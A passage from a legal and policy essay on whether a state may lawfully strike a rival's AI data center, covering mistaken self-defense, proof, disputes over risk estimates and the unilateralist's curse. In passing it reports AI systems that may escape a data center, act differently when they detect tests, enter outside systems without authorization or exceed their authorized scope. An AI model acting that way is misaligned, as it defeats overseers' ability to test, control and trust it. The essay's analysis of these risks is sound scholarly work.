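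Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. If the military use makes such a site a lawful target, the attacker must still take precautions and weigh the expected civilian harm against the concrete military advantage. This test is narrower than proportionality in self-defense, which concerns the whole response. It applies to a particular attack and covers only harm to civilians and civilian objects. That harm may extend far beyond the building if the attack damages a hospital's records or a city's payment system.

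Attacks on data centers can disrupt civilian services far beyond the site. According to Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's cloud facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early March 2026 caused fires and power failures and disrupted banking, payments, transport and food deliveries. The strikes came amid claims that commercial cloud services were supporting military AI, and after reports that American forces had used AI to help select roughly 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours.

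Those reports do not prove that the buildings Iran hit were used for military work, and Buzatu finds that the public record does not establish it either. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target before striking. If it lacks enough information to conclude that a site is military, it must treat the site as civilian. Cloud systems make verification difficult because operators can move work between buildings, and outsiders cannot easily see which building is running a military program.

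Buzatu recommends that governments keep military computing apart from civilian services as far as they can, and cites South Korea's dedicated defense data center as an example. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, also stress that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in war. If B separated the two, an attack by A would spare hospitals and banks, but A would also lose one of its strongest reasons to hold back.

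## Whether an honest but mistaken belief can justify force

Necessity and proportionality depend on facts, and A may have the facts wrong. Take the earlier case of an intercepted order from B's leaders to disable A's power grid. A bombs the data center and tells the Security Council that it acted in self-defense. A month later, it learns that the order was part of a military exercise and that B never planned to attack. A made a mistake of fact, which is an honest but false belief about the circumstances on which a legal right depends.

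Lawyers could judge A by any of three standards. The strictest requires that the danger was real. The middle one requires that A's belief was honest and was reasonable given the evidence it had at the time. The most lenient requires only that A honestly believed it was in danger. The table applies these standards to four versions of the strike, assuming that A met every other condition of self-defense.

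| What was true and what A knew | The danger must have been real | The belief must have been honest and reasonable | Honest belief is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order was genuine, and A had good evidence of it | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| The order was an exercise, but a careful government would have believed it | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| The order was an exercise, and A skipped a check that would have shown this | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful |
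| B had ordered an attack, but A knew nothing of it and struck to win the race | Lawful, if only the facts count | Unlawful | Unlawful |

An intercepted order is easier to judge than A's 10 percent estimate because an order is either genuine or not, while a 10 percent risk may have been real even if nothing happens.

### The danger must have been real

Article 51 allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", so a government's belief that one has occurred is not enough. Leys argues that a mistaken claim of self-defense, even a reasonable one, is normally invalid because defensive force must be necessary to respond to an armed attack, and no force can be necessary to respond to an attack that doesn't exist. He cites David Linnan, who studied the downing of an Iranian airliner by the American warship *Vincennes* and found little support in precedent or scholarship for a right of mistaken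 self-defense.

The leading judicial statement comes from *Oil Platforms*, in which Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over attacks on its oil installations. The treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction let each side take measures necessary to protect its essential security interests, and the United States asked for some discretion in judging what was necessary. The Court answered that the requirement of necessity in self-defense is "strict and objective, leaving no room for any 'measure of discretion'". It also examined whether Iran had actually fired the missile and laid the mine that prompted the American attacks, rather than whether American commanders had good reason to think so.

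That sentence may not cover every mistake. The Court was discussing whether the American response was necessary, and nobody had proved that the United States was wrong about who fired the missile. The Court therefore never had to decide what happens when a careful government is mistaken.

The status of the ruling is also open to dispute. The Court rejected Iran's claim because the attacks had not interfered with the freedom of commerce that the treaty protected. In Kooijmans (2003), *Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans*, the judge objected that this was the only issue before the Court and called its finding on self-defense an *obiter dictum*, a remark the decision did not require. *The Oil Platforms Case*, a later critique, concludes that the Court dealt inadequately with the law of self-defense. Even so, governments and scholars treat the Court's words as weighty authority, and no later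 judgment has softened them.

The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility seem to support the strict view, because they do not list mistake among the circumstances that can excuse an otherwise unlawful act. The six they list are consent, self-defense, countermeasures, *force majeure* (an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control), distress and necessity. The International cyber law: interactive toolkit's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)* infers that a mistake is no excuse in its own right and cannot help a state establish any of the six. It adds that a few authorities have suggested otherwise, often without explaining why.

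The articles' silence on mistake does not rule out a defense based on reasonable belief. As Buchan notes, the Commission said that its articles lay down no general rule on whether responsibility requires fault, which depends on the particular obligation. A could therefore argue that it needs no separate excuse for its mistake because the right of self-defense itself covers reasonable beliefs. The articles do not confirm that argument either, so its success depends on Article 51 and customary law.

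An older case also appears to favor the strict standard. In October 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, a Russian fleet in the North Sea mistook British trawlers near the Dogger Bank for Japanese torpedo boats and opened fire, killing two fishermen. An international commission found that no torpedo boats had been there and that the firing was not justifiable, though it said its findings cast no discredit on the Russian admiral's ability or humanity. Russia paid compensation. Sen and Ahmad (2021), in *The Downing of Flight PS752*, read this as absolute liability, under which a state is liable for its mistakes however careful it was. But the commission's job was to establish facts, not to interpret a rule on self-defense, and it reported 40 years before the Charter. Its findings are also compatible with the view that the Russians were at fault for not looking more carefully before firing.

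### The belief must have been honest and reasonable

Iran's downing of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020 prompted Marko Milanovic to write a series of posts for EJIL: Talk! on mistakes of fact in the use of lethal force. He found the arguments for an objective rule strong, but tentatively suggested a limited exception for honest and objectively reasonable mistakes. The exception would cover on-the-spot reactions in which the state believes it faces the kind of emergency Webster described in the *Caroline* dispute, with no moment for deliberation.

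Some state practice supports a defense of honest mistake. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The United States said the captain had believed a military aircraft was about to attack his ship. In the diplomatic debate that followed, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, West Germany, Argentina and Brazil seemed to accept that such an error might not make a state legally responsible. Sen and Ahmad find the governments' positions too contradictory to establish a custom, and describe the defense as at best "emerging". Sympathy for an ally may also explain some of the statements.

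The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes a similar view of cyber operations. It requires a reasonable determination that an armed attack has occurred or is about to occur, and says that others should assess that determination on the information available at the time, not on what came to light later. Bethlehem's principles set a similar test. Both texts show how lawyers who advise governments tend to frame the question.

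This standard is attractive because governments must act on what they know. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. As Leys recounts, its officers had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, and the temperature on board had reached 45 degrees Celsius. They thought the Americans were trying to sink them, and they had a nuclear torpedo and authority to fire it without further orders. But the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, did not believe they were under attack and refused his consent.

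If the officers had fired, they would have acted on a false but understandable belief. Under a reasonableness standard, firing the torpedo might have been lawful self-defense, although it could still have failed the proportionality test. Under the strict standard, it would have been an unlawful attack. The episode supports both sides of the argument because it shows how little time and information a defender may have, and how dangerous it would be to give legal protection to a mistaken first shot.

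Milanovic's exception would not help A. The crew of the *Vincennes* had minutes to decide, whereas A had weeks to look for a second source, find out whether B had an exercise planned, or confront B with the intercepted order. A therefore cannot claim that it had no moment for deliberation. It would need a broader version of the standard that also covers planned operations, which has less support in state practice.

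Even under the broader version, A would have to show that it had looked for innocent explanations and had not simply collected evidence for the conclusion it feared. If A used an AI system to analyze the intercepts, it would also have to show that it had trained the system on sound data, tested it under realistic conditions and protected it against tampering. Because an error could start a war, there is a good argument for requiring more, such as very high confidence in the system's results and deliberate attempts to fool it before anyone relies on it. There is hardly any state practice on whether these further steps are required.

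A third state might also have planted the false order to provoke a war between A and B. That would make A's error more understandable but would not necessarily make its belief reasonable, because governments know that rivals forge evidence. A might plead *force majeure* instead, but that plea would fail because nothing forced A to launch the strike. It would also fail if A had helped cause the situation or assumed the risk. The state that planted the order could also bear responsibility, particularly if it foresaw the bombing.

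### Honest belief is enough

Governments have at times claimed something close to a right to judge for themselves whether they are in danger. In 1928, while negotiating the Kellogg-Briand Pact, US Secretary of State Frank Kellogg wrote that a nation "alone is competent to decide" whether circumstances require a war of self-defense. Several signatories made similar statements.

Germany's leaders relied on those statements at Nuremberg to defend the invasion of Norway. They argued that Germany alone could decide whether preventive action was necessary, and that its decision was conclusive. The tribunal rejected this argument and held that whether a state had acted in self-defense must ultimately be open to "investigation and adjudication if international law is ever to be enforced". A state may have to make the first decision alone, but others may later find that it was wrong.

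This passage does not settle whether the strict standard or reasonable belief applies, because a court can investigate either. But under it, a state cannot establish that its force was justified just by announcing what it believed. A court could also investigate whether a belief was honest, but it would usually have to rely on evidence held by the state whose honesty was in doubt. Sen and Ahmad point out that it would be unrealistic to make the victim prove that the attacker did not believe its own claim.

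The Norwegian case also bears on a state that strikes for the wrong reasons and later discovers that the danger was real. Documents that German forces captured after the invasion showed that the Allies had been preparing to occupy ports and airfields in Norway. The tribunal still rejected Germany's claim of self-defense, because Germany had invaded to gain bases from which to attack Britain and France. If A bombed B to win the AI race and later found proof that B had ordered an attack, the tribunal's reasoning would count heavily against A.

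The best authority for a more subjective test comes from human rights law and concerns force used by individuals. In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army, believing that the three were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. All three were unarmed, and the car contained no bomb. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights held that the use of force may be justified if an honest belief, held for good reasons at the time, later proves mistaken. In *Armani Da Silva v. United Kingdom* (2016), about a man whom London police had mistaken for a suicide bomber, the court explained that the main question is whether the belief was honest and genuine, and that the officer's reasons for it, or lack of them, help to answer that question.

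In *McCann*, the court accepted the soldiers' own actions but found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life because of how it planned and controlled the operation. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar and had given the soldiers mistaken assessments as if they were facts. Sen and Ahmad are therefore wrong to cite the case as excluding state responsibility when agents act on an honest belief. If the same distinction applied between states, a pilot who trusted A's briefing might escape blame, but the officials who prepared the briefing and spent weeks planning the strike on the data center would have to explain how they had got it wrong.

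The requirement of a real danger has the strongest authority of the three standards in the law of self-defense. Reasonable belief has respectable support, mainly for split-second decisions. There is almost no authority for treating honest belief alone as enough to justify a planned attack on another state.

### Justification and excuse

Criminal lawyers distinguish a justification, which makes an act permissible, from an excuse, which leaves the act wrong but makes it unfair to blame the person fully, or at all. Someone who breaks down a stranger's door to rescue a child from a fire has a justification, while a driver who hits a parked car during an unforeseeable seizure has an excuse.

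Whether A's reasonable mistake justifies its strike or only excuses it determines whether B may defend itself while A's aircraft are on their way. In the *Ministries* case (1949), in which an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried senior German officials, the judges held that "there can be no self-defense against self-defense". If the mistake justifies the strike, B may not shoot down the aircraft, even though B has attacked nobody and knows it, and B's allies may not help defend it. If the mistake only excuses the strike, the strike is still unlawful and B may resist.

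Few people would accept that B must let its engineers die because A has misread an exercise. This is a strong reason to treat reasonable mistake as an excuse at most. Treating it as a justification also leads to a contradiction when both governments are mistaken. Suppose B sees A's preparations and reasonably but wrongly thinks A is about to use nuclear weapons. If reasonable beliefs justify force, each state may attack and neither may resist. The strict standard avoids this result because it depends on the facts rather than on what each government believes.

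International law does not clearly separate justifications from excuses. The articles on state responsibility put consent and self-defense, which look like justifications, in the same list as distress and *force majeure*, which look more like excuses. Writers also use the terms loosely. For instance, *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* describes self-defense as excusing incidental violations of a country's sovereignty when a state uses force against an armed group there. On that account, the host country's sovereignty has still been violated, but the defending state is not held responsible.

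Treating A's mistake as an excuse would not entitle B to use whatever force it chose after the bombing, because self-defense does not cover punishment. If A discovers its error, recalls its forces, contacts B at once and hands over the evidence that misled it, B has little need to use force. But B would have to believe A, and it might suspect that the apology was meant to delay its response while A prepared another strike. Letting B's investigators examine the intercepts would be more convincing than a statement of regret.

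Some moral philosophers hold that only the facts determine whether force is right. Steinhoff (2020), in *The indispensable mental element of justification*, objects that such a theory cannot guide anyone, because people can act only on what they have reason to believe. He would require a justified true belief that the conditions for force exist. On his account, A's strike would lack justification if the order was an exercise, however careful A had been. It would also lack justification if A had attacked for selfish reasons and was right by luck.

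In *R v. Dadson* (1850), an English court considered a man who used force without knowing the facts that might have justified it. A constable shot a thief who was running away with stolen wood. The law at the time allowed him to shoot an escaping felon, and the thief's earlier convictions made him one, but the constable did not know about them. The court upheld the constable's conviction. Steinhoff's arguments and this case show why a state might need both a real danger and good evidence of it to justify force, but neither can settle the law between states.

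### Proof and secret intelligence

A state that claims self-defense must prove the facts that support its claim, so the claim fails if the evidence after the attack leaves those facts in doubt. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States' claim about the mine failed because the Court found the evidence against Iran "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

How much proof A needs is less certain. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in *Oil Platforms* that the Court had not said what standard it was applying. The Court had demanded a high degree of certainty for a charge of exceptional gravity in *Corfu Channel*, and in the 2007 *Bosnia* case, which concerned genocide, it required "fully conclusive" evidence for such charges. Many scholars propose "clear and convincing" evidence for self-defense, a standard between bare probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Governments have used similar language.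 When the United States reported its attack on Afghanistan to the Security Council in October 2001, it said it had "clear and compelling information" that al-Qaeda had played a central role in the September 11 attacks.

*Corfu Channel* gives A some help, because B controls the laboratory and the test results. The Court said that a state cannot always obtain direct proof of what happens on another state's territory, and it allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. But the inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. A could rely on intercepted messages, purchases and unexplained silences, provided that together they indicated a planned attack and did not fit an exercise or an ordinary research project equally well.

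Secrecy makes this harder. A's best evidence may come from an agent in B's laboratory or a weakness in B's communications, and publishing it could get the agent killed or let B fix the weakness. When the United States withdrew from the *Nicaragua* case in January 1985, it said much of its evidence was sensitive intelligence, which it would not present in public or before a court that included two judges from Warsaw Pact countries. The worry was understandable, but judges cannot take into account evidence they have not seen.

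When a state keeps such evidence to itself, outsiders may be unable to say with confidence whether it made a reasonable mistake, a careless one or none at all. This is still true of an American strike in Sudan in August 1998. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies, the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory near Khartoum with cruise missiles. It claimed self-defense and said the plant was linked to chemical weapons. The main physical evidence was a soil sample that the CIA had obtained secretly. Sudan denied the charge and asked for a UN investigation, but the United States opposed one and the Security Council did not send investigators. Journalists and some American officials later questioned the evidence.

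Disclosure can also persuade. In October 1962 the American ambassador showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and other governments could see what the United States was describing. But the satellite images that the United States showed the Council in February 2003 accompanied claims about Iraq's weapons that proved false. That same month its lawyers showed the judges in *Oil Platforms* images of what they said were Iranian missile sites, but did not prove that Iran had fired the missile at issue. A photograph of a missile is easier to interpret than an AI laboratory's internal messages, which may need expert explanation even if they are authentic.

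Secret intelligence causes different problems under each standard. If the danger must have been real, A must reveal enough intelligence to prove it in order to win. If reasonable belief is enough, A must also reveal the weaknesses of its sources, because judging whether its belief was reasonable requires seeing the evidence for and against it that was available at the time. If honest belief were enough, A could reveal almost nothing and rely on its officials' word, so the most lenient standard would reward secrecy.

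Leys argues that an objective test gives states a reason to record what their autonomous weapons detect, so that they can defend their decisions later. He notes that this is harder with expendable weapons such as Israel's Harpy drone, which crashes into the radar it attacks and may destroy the only record of why it did so. A could avoid a similar loss of evidence by keeping the original intercepts, the competing analyses and a dated record of its decision. Those records would not make a mistaken strike lawful under the strict standard, but they could greatly affect what happened next.

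### Where sincerity counts

If A's strike was unlawful, A must make full reparation for the injury it caused. Sincerity does little to reduce the compensation owed for material damage, because the damage is the same whatever A believed. It has more influence on the rest of the settlement, such as the wording of an apology, whether A must punish anyone, and whether the two governments can settle without arguing over blame. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States apologized for its mistake and paid $28 million for the damage to China's buildings and another $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed by the *Vincennes*, without admitting legal liability.

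Some lawyers would turn this practice into law. Leys discusses a proposal by the American scholar Rebecca Crootof for "war torts", under which a state would pay for harm done by its autonomous weapons without accepting moral blame. He thinks it could also work when such a weapon fires in mistaken self-defense, and might give leaders a way out of a crisis. *Mistakes of Fact in Use of Force Against Civilian Aircraft* (Regojo Montero, 2022) describes how fields of international law treat mistakes differently. One way to reconcile them would be to let a reasonable mistake reduce what a state owes without removing its responsibility.

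Other governments also respond differently to a mistake than to a deliberate attack. After the *Vincennes* incident, the Security Council expressed "deep distress" at the loss of life but did not condemn the United States. In 2019 President Trump suggested that a "loose and stupid" Iranian officer had shot down an American drone by mistake, which made it easier for him not to retaliate. Leys observes that states may find it useful to blame an error even when they suspect the act was deliberate. A forgiving reaction therefore does not always show that a government believed the explanation, and it is even weaker evidence that the government thought the act lawful.

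A state's conduct before and after the event affects how others receive its explanation. In January 2020, Iranian forces expecting an American attack misidentified the Ukrainian airliner less than two minutes after takeoff and shot it down, killing 176 people. Iran later told the International Court that the shootdown had happened "inadvertently and due to human error", according to Babel's *UIA Flight PS752 Crash*. But it had left the airport open that night, and at first it blamed the crash on a technical fault. The BESA Center's *International Law and the Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* argues that both facts made Iran more culpable, even if the mistake was honest. If A hides its error for a month after discovering it, other governments may reasonably doubt that its belief was ever sincere.

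Whether the belief was sincere matters most for the people who gave the order. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), the crime of aggression applies only to people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action. That could include a president who ordered the strike, but not the pilot. The leader must also have planned, prepared, started or carried out an act of aggression that, by its "character, gravity and scale", is a manifest violation of the UN Charter.

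Because the violation must be "manifest", a state can break the law without any of its leaders committing this crime. Many lawyers take the word to exclude minor uses of force and cases where the law is unsettled. A's leaders would say they had fired a few missiles at one building and relied on a reading of imminence that some governments accept. Prosecutors would answer that bombing another country's territory is a standard example of aggression, and that a strike that kills only a few people can be grave enough if it risks a nuclear war. No international court has yet convicted anyone under this definition, so the boundary is unclear.

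Mistake of fact is a separate defense under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, which excludes criminal responsibility if the mistake negates the mental element of the crime. For aggression, prosecutors must prove that the leader was aware of the facts that made the use of force inconsistent with the Charter. If A's president honestly believed that the intercepted order was genuine, the president would have lacked that awareness and should be acquitted, even though A had broken the law.

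The belief may not even have to be reasonable. In the discussion below Opinio Juris' *MH17 Should Be Framed as Murder, Not as a War Crime* (2014), about an airliner destroyed over Ukraine, one participant explained that even an unreasonable mistake rules out a crime that depends on what the accused knew. Another replied that customary law also punishes wanton or reckless attacks, whatever the attacker thought. That dispute concerned war crimes. *“Mistakes” In War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) also concerns war crimes, and finds significant evidence that some supposed mistakes are criminal. A careless commander might therefore face a war crimes charge for hitting civilians even if A's president had a defense to aggression. A judge is also less likely to accept that a careless belief was sincere, and could conclude that a president who ignored every warning knew the truth.

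The defense covers mistakes of fact but not mistakes of law. Suppose A's president had seen no order to attack and knew that B had not decided to harm A, but sincerely believed that a 10 percent risk of catastrophe entitled A to strike. The president's mistake was about what the Charter permits, not about B's intentions, and prosecutors need not prove that a leader knew the strike was illegal. The president's lawyers would have to argue that the violation was not manifest.

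The question of honest mistake might never reach the ICC, which cannot try nationals of states outside the Rome Statute for aggression unless the Security Council refers the case. The United States, China and Russia are all outside the statute.

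## When states disagree about the risk itself

The rules on mistake suit a belief that turns out to be true or false, such as A's belief that the intercepted order was genuine. They are harder to apply to A's 10 percent estimate, because a safe day 0 would not prove it wrong.

When A says that B's project is too dangerous and B says that it isn't, they may disagree about what B's system can do, how likely a disaster is given what it can do, or how much risk is tolerable.

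| What A and B dispute | A's view | B's view | What they agree on | Is someone mistaken about a fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's abilities | It can already copy itself out of the data center | It cannot | A system that could do this must not design its successor | Yes |
| The probability of disaster | 10 percent | 0.1 percent | Every test result | Only if an estimate can be unreasonable |
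| The tolerable risk | 1 percent is too much | 1 percent is acceptable | The probability is 1 percent | No |

### Abilities, probabilities and tolerance

The dispute over abilities fits the law on mistake well, because whether the system can copy itself is a question of fact that a test might settle. If A bombs the data center and inspectors later find that the system never had the ability, A made a mistake of fact, and lawyers can judge it by whichever standard of belief they think the law requires. But tests are better at proving an ability than at ruling one out. A single escape from a sealed test network proves that the system can escape, while repeated failures may only mean that the testers gave it the wrong instructions, or that it behaved differently because it could tell it was in a test. B could therefore be honestly wrong about what its own system can do.

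The dispute over probability is harder to resolve. Suppose A and B have read the same test results, but A puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent and B puts it at 0.1 percent. A disaster would be strong evidence for A's figure, which makes it 100 times as likely as B's does, but that evidence would come too late. A safe launch would be only 1.11 times as likely on B's figure as on A's (99.9 percent against 90 percent). After one safe launch, an observer who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would give B's a 53 percent chance of being right. The evidence would favor B by 20 to 1 only after 29 safe launches of comparable systems.

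If state A strikes first, nobody will ever know whether the fear behind the strike was correct. Luban, an American philosopher and law professor, makes this point about preventive wars in general in his article *Preventive War* (2004).

A court therefore couldn't establish that A's figure was false, but might find it unreasonable. A might have ignored test results that pointed the other way. Its forecasters' past 10 percent warnings might hardly ever have come true. Or A might apply 10 percent to B's project and 1 percent to a nearly identical project of its own. But both states' estimates could pass these checks. Luban uses the philosopher John Rawls's phrase "burdens of judgment" to explain why reasonable people reach different conclusions, and adds that people seldom judge rationally when the stakes are very high. If both estimates are reasonable, a rule based on reasonable belief would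 let A bomb a project that B reasonably considers safe.

In the dispute over tolerance, both governments put the risk at 1 percent. A would stop any project above 0.1 percent, while B would accept up to 5 percent because it expects new medicines and faster growth. Neither is mistaken, so even the most lenient standard for mistaken belief is irrelevant. A's complaint is about fairness, because B chooses the risk and receives most of the benefits, while A's people share the danger without having agreed to it. That is a serious moral complaint, like objecting to a neighbor who stores explosives and is honest about the odds of an explosion. But no treaty or custom sets a level of AI risk above which a state must stop.

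Real disputes mix all of these. Delaney lists three questions that divide reasonable people who think about sabotage: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make advanced AI safe, and how much value there is in a future shared with China. More research could narrow the disagreement about safety, but it would help less with the question about China, which depends mainly on what people value.

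Governments also have a motive to disguise a dispute over how much risk is acceptable as one over how likely harm is, because "your project is unsafe" sounds better than "we are less willing to take risks than you are". Outsiders could ask each government to state separately how likely it thinks harm is and how much risk it would accept, and to say whether it applies the same limit to projects at home.

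### What could make A's estimate reasonable in late 2026

A could cite respected pessimists such as Barnett and Scher (2025), whose *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls loss of control the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon and says it would probably lead to human extinction. B could cite equally serious skeptics from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much toward the other during the study. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. One of the best was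 expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only 1 point.

The study suggests that neither A's estimate nor B's is unusual, and that more discussion might not bring the two governments together. It gives little direct support for a 10 percent risk from this project, because the participants were estimating the risk from all AI over most of a century. If a 20 percent risk were spread evenly over 50 major launches, each would carry a risk of less than half a percent. A would have to explain why so much of the danger lies in B's next step. It might argue that the danger should be concentrated at the point where an AI system designs its own successor, but that is a theory about AI, not a finding of the survey.

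Druzin and colleagues note that most experts who warn of an existential threat say that the risk is unclear and that nobody can rule it out, not that it is highly probable. This view supports taking precautions, but it is different from estimating the risk at 10 percent.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February, concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a large-scale loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A could cite this finding as a reason not to rely too heavily on B's reassuring test results. B could reply that the experts disagreed widely about the likelihood of losing control and did not assess B's project. A could respond that the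 report was written before AI agents entered outside systems without authorization that summer.

Developers' own warnings deserve particular attention because developers have inside knowledge of their systems, and stopping costs them money. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI was pausing the training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of a model that, in internal tests, did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry".

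These statements are good evidence that a leading developer can find its own controls inadequate, and that the step B is planning is now realistic. They are weaker evidence about B, whose system and safeguards may be different. Companies can also have commercial or political reasons to sound alarmed. If B uses similar methods, A can fairly ask how B will avoid the same failures, and a refusal to answer would count against B. The pause shows that a developer may stop voluntarily when it sees a problem, which weakens the claim that only force would work.

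A's best evidence would come from B's project. Suppose A obtained a memo in which B's safety team put the risk at 8 percent while B's government was publicly saying 0.1 percent. A's estimate would then look much more reasonable, and part of the dispute would be about B's honesty.

### If every state may act on its own estimate

A might propose changing the law so that a state may stop a foreign AI project that it sincerely believes to be too dangerous. The argument from reciprocity against this proposal has five steps:

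1. A legal right to use force must be open to every state on the same terms.
2. A claims a right to attack a project if A's own honest estimate of the risk is above A's own threshold.
3. Every other state may therefore attack a project if its own honest estimate is above its own threshold.
4. At least one state will sincerely judge A's project to be too dangerous.
5. That state may therefore attack A.

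The Charter supports the first step, because it rests on the sovereign equality of its members. A could try to avoid the third step by narrowing its claim, for example to estimates that are reasonable as well as honest. But governments seldom think their own fears are unreasonable. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, observes that the main charges the United States made against Iraq in 2003 (weapons of mass destruction, recent aggressive wars and belligerent rhetoric) also applied to the United States. He thinks even a carefully drafted doctrine of preventive war would be regularly misapplied, because most people believe the threats their country faces are unjust and the threats it poses are just.

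The fourth step is a safe prediction because A's project is due to reach the same point as B's. Like A's scientists, B's scientists may trust their own safety methods and distrust the other state's. Other states may fear both projects.

State A could accept the conclusion and say, "If our project becomes that dangerous, you should stop us too." This position is consistent, and it resembles the standoff that supporters of mutual sabotage hope to stabilize. Anyone who objects must then argue that such a world would be worse for everyone.

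Luban thinks that if the law let rival states attack on the basis of uncertain forecasts, each would become a threat to the other for that reason alone. Neither could predict when the other's estimate of the risk would be high enough for it to attack, so each would have a reason to strike first. Luban takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who described people who may have to shoot in self-defense to avoid being shot in self-defense. Luban stresses that the danger exists even if every government acts in good faith.

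Dipert (2006) disputes this in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*. He argues that letting all states fight preventive wars need not produce more wars than forbidding them, and cites simulations of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. "Tit for tat", a strategy of copying the other player's last move, does well in such games. But a player using it responds to something the other player has already done, whereas A would be responding to a forecast about a single step and might not get another round.

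Barnett and Scher largely share A's fear, but they prefer an internationally agreed halt to a world in which countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They rate the risk of war in that world as high and the risk of losing control as medium, which is lower than if the United States raced ahead with a national project.

### The unilateralist's curse

A further problem with a rule based on each state's own judgment is that when several well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, only one of them has to overestimate a bad step's value for it to be taken. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem mathematically. In one of its examples, twenty countries consider spraying sulfates into the air to cool the planet. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth does it anyway.

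If each of N actors has an independent probability p of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose B's project is safe, but each of five states able to sabotage it has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to attack. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. With ten such states, it rises to 65 percent. Real governments' errors are correlated, because governments read the same research and allies share intelligence. If all five states always made the same mistake together, the chance would stay at 10 percent, so the realistic figure for five states is probably between 10 and 41 percent.

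None of this requires bad motives. Bostrom and colleagues recall the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

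The same arithmetic counts against B. If five states could each launch a dangerous system, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one would launch is also 41 percent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors in such situations follow existing laws if the problem would disappear when everyone did so. The ban on preventive force meets that condition for attacks, but there is no comparable rule for launches. They note that where only national laws apply, the most optimistic country is the most likely to go ahead. A can fairly complain that it must follow a common rule while B need not, but that complaint supports a common rule on launches rather than a right to attack.

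Bostrom and colleagues also advise an actor that cannot consult the others to consider when its decision would matter. A's strike makes a difference only if every other capable state has decided not to strike, and their restraint suggests that A may be overestimating the danger. A should therefore demand stronger evidence than it would if it were the only state able to strike, and the evidence should be stronger still as the number of capable states grows.

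*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, raises a historical objection to this advice. It stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede it is unclear whether more conformity would have improved history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The objection is reasonable for leaks and scientific discoveries, where the lone actor mainly spreads information. It is much less persuasive for bombing, because a mistaken attack kills people and may start a war.

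### Whether waiting for agreement could be fatal

A's best reply is that everyone may die if it waits for other states to agree and its fear is correct. To test this, suppose a project will end in disaster unless someone stops it, and each of the five states independently has a 60 percent chance of recognizing the danger. Each state still has a 10 percent chance of judging a safe project dangerous.

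| How many states must be convinced before anyone attacks | Chance of attacking a safe project | Chance of attacking a project that would end in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41 percent | 99 percent |
| Three of the five | 0.9 percent | 68 percent |
| All five | 0.001 percent | 8 percent |

A's reply is convincing against a demand for unanimity, which would leave 92 percent of the truly dangerous projects alone. It is less convincing against a requirement that three states agree. Whether A should be free to act alone then depends on how common dangerous projects are, which is what A and B disagree about. If one in ten is dangerous, as A's estimate implies, allowing any single state to act adds about 12 attacks on safe projects for each additional dangerous one attacked. If B's figure of one in a thousand is right, it adds about 1,300.

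A might answer that even 1,300 needless attacks would be better than human extinction. But an attack may only delay a dangerous project, and it creates new dangers. If each attack had a 3 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, 12 attacks would have a 31 percent chance of starting at least one, and 1,300 would almost certainly start one.

The reply that waiting may be fatal is a strong argument against B's deadline, but a much weaker one for a missile strike by A. B can reverse a pause by resuming work, but it may be unable to reverse a launch. A and B could agree to a pause without agreeing on the risk, provided that both thought learning more was worth a few months' delay.

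### Sufficient threat and preventive war

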